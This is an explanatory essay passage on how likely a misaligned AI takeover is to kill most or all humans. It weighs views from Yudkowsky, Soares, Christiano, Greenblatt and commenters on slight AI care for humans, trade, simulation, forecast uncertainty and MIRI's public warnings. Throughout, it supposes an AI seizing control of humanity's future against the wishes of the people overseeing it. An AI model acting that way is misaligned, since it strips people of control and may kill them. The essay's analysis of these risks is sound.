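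Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a probability in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they don't expect slight care to lead to a happy outcome. In a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount to spare people. But like Soares, he thought this about as hard to achieve as complete care. He compared it to writing an operating system that is usually DOS, an old system, but occasionally Windows 11. The programmers would still have to write all of Windows 11. The comparison explains why a small amount of precisely correct care might be as hard to build as a large amount, but it is less informative about how often training produces some cruder concern by accident.

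Soares doubts that selling people to aliens is more than 50% likely to save them, because that outcome looks too specific to him. He understood Greenblatt to believe it was that likely. Soares told Christiano, though, that he wasn't arguing with high confidence against humanity having a small future in an alien zoo, around a single star, or on an asteroid turned into a computer.

### Why the numbers are soft

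Forecasters often start with how frequently similar events have happened. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected possible comparisons for a catastrophe caused by superhuman AI, but acknowledged that such an AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The evidence on whether an AI would care slightly about humans is similarly thin. When Greenblatt pointed out that humans give some weight to the preferences of weaker beings, a reader objected that he was generalising from one example. The objection is correct, but it also applies to anyone who explains human kindness as a product of special circumstances, because we know of no other intelligent species.

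Estimates of whether trade would save humanity also depend on unsettled philosophical disputes. Christiano thinks decision-theoretic arguments for cooperation are quite strong when cooperating takes so few resources, and he considers them a more important reason for survival than any intrinsic kindness an AI might have. Soares said that evidential cooperation in large worlds had looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely. Even people who accept such trades disagree about how much measure (weight among possible worlds) successful worlds have, and so about whether their survivors would have enough to offer an AI.

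Nobody can test these estimates against results, because a takeover could happen only once and might leave nobody alive to check them. Christiano said that he might give 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, and that readers should treat his figures as having half a significant figure. Greenblatt called his notes low-effort and regretted that LessWrong had featured them instead of something better on the subject.

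Christiano and Greenblatt both estimate about 50%, but their agreement is weak evidence because they rely on many of the same arguments, and people who don't know an answer often say something near 50%. A commenter whose figures were close to Christiano's thought the similarity mainly reflected how uninformative such numbers are. An estimate near 50% can also hide sharp disagreement. Someone who found Greenblatt's 85% chance of a motive and a sceptic's 12% equally convincing would estimate just under 50%, which neither of them believes.

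Greenblatt also sets aside the possibility that our world is a simulation, which he calls a huge complication. His figures describe what would happen in the real world, or in a simulation that its creators keep running faithfully. But the creators might end the simulation when an AI takes over, or rescue the people inside it. They might also have chosen to simulate an unusual history, in which case its outcome would reveal little about how takeovers usually go. If most people with our experiences live in such simulations, what happens to us could depend more on the creators' plans than on the AI's motives.

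### What the estimates should change

Greenblatt thinks that, on typical views, people should act much the same whether a takeover would kill 25% of people or 90%, because humanity would lose control of its future in either case. Christiano likewise considers the probability of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10%, 50% or 90%. A reader compared the decision to protecting a house from a flood, saying they would take similar precautions whether the chance of flooding this week were 30% or 80%.

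The figures matter more to people who mainly want to stay alive. Suppose Felix thinks that rapid AI development has a 40% chance of leading to a takeover, and that he will live as long as he wants if there is no takeover. He thinks a long pause would give him a 70% chance of living that long, since he might die of old age during it. If a takeover has a 90% chance of killing him, rapid development gives him a 64% chance of survival, so he should prefer the pause. If a takeover has a 50% chance of killing him, his chance of survival rises to 80%, so he should prefer rapid development. For someone who cares mainly about humanity keeping control of its future, the risk is 40% in both cases.

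One reader worried that people might hear from Christiano's estimate that half of takeovers kill everyone, and imagine that in the other half a slightly kind AI lets them live long and happy lives. That might not sound so bad compared with ageing and dying while AI development is on hold. The reader wanted Christiano to say more about the terrible things that could happen to survivors. Christiano replied that he had mentioned the loss of control, and that he didn't think misaligned AI was responsible for most of the risk of extreme suffering. He found losing control with a 50% chance of death about 70% as alarming as losing control with a 90% chance. He thought this difference mattered very little compared with whether people believe a takeover could happen at all.

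MIRI, the institute Soares heads, said in its 2024 communications strategy that it wants to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It says nothing less will stop misaligned AI from destroying humanity. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that such warnings could mislead people, because most people care much more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. If death isn't nearly certain, the commenter argued, telling people that it is could frighten them into supporting a cause that serves somebody else's priorities. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that a missed emissions target will soon kill everyone.

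Soares denied misleading anyone. He said his essay was about a wholly indifferent AI, and he saw no need to mention exotic afterlives in every warning. He agreed it would be wrong to say humanity will die if he meant only that people would be confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought that outcome unlikely. He also doubted that most people, on reflection, would care mainly about themselves and their loved ones.

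Soares's defence works for the essay, which states its assumption, but public warnings that everyone will die usually omit it. The defence then depends on whether the speaker thinks death is very likely. A critic of MIRI's message accepted that saying "everyone will die" would be reasonable for someone who put the chance above 75%, but doubted that Soares and Yudkowsky put it that high.

The word "doom" also causes confusion because people define it differently. *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a small survey of effective altruists in December 2025, asked for the mildest outcome that respondents would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 who answered didn't count an AI takeover without mass deaths as doom. Christiano and Soares both consider such a takeover a grave loss, so they could give a much higher probability of doom than these respondents while expecting the same events.

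Campaigners can also warn the public without giving odds. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman present these as possibilities that people can work to avoid, and hope that describing them publicly will build support for preventing them.
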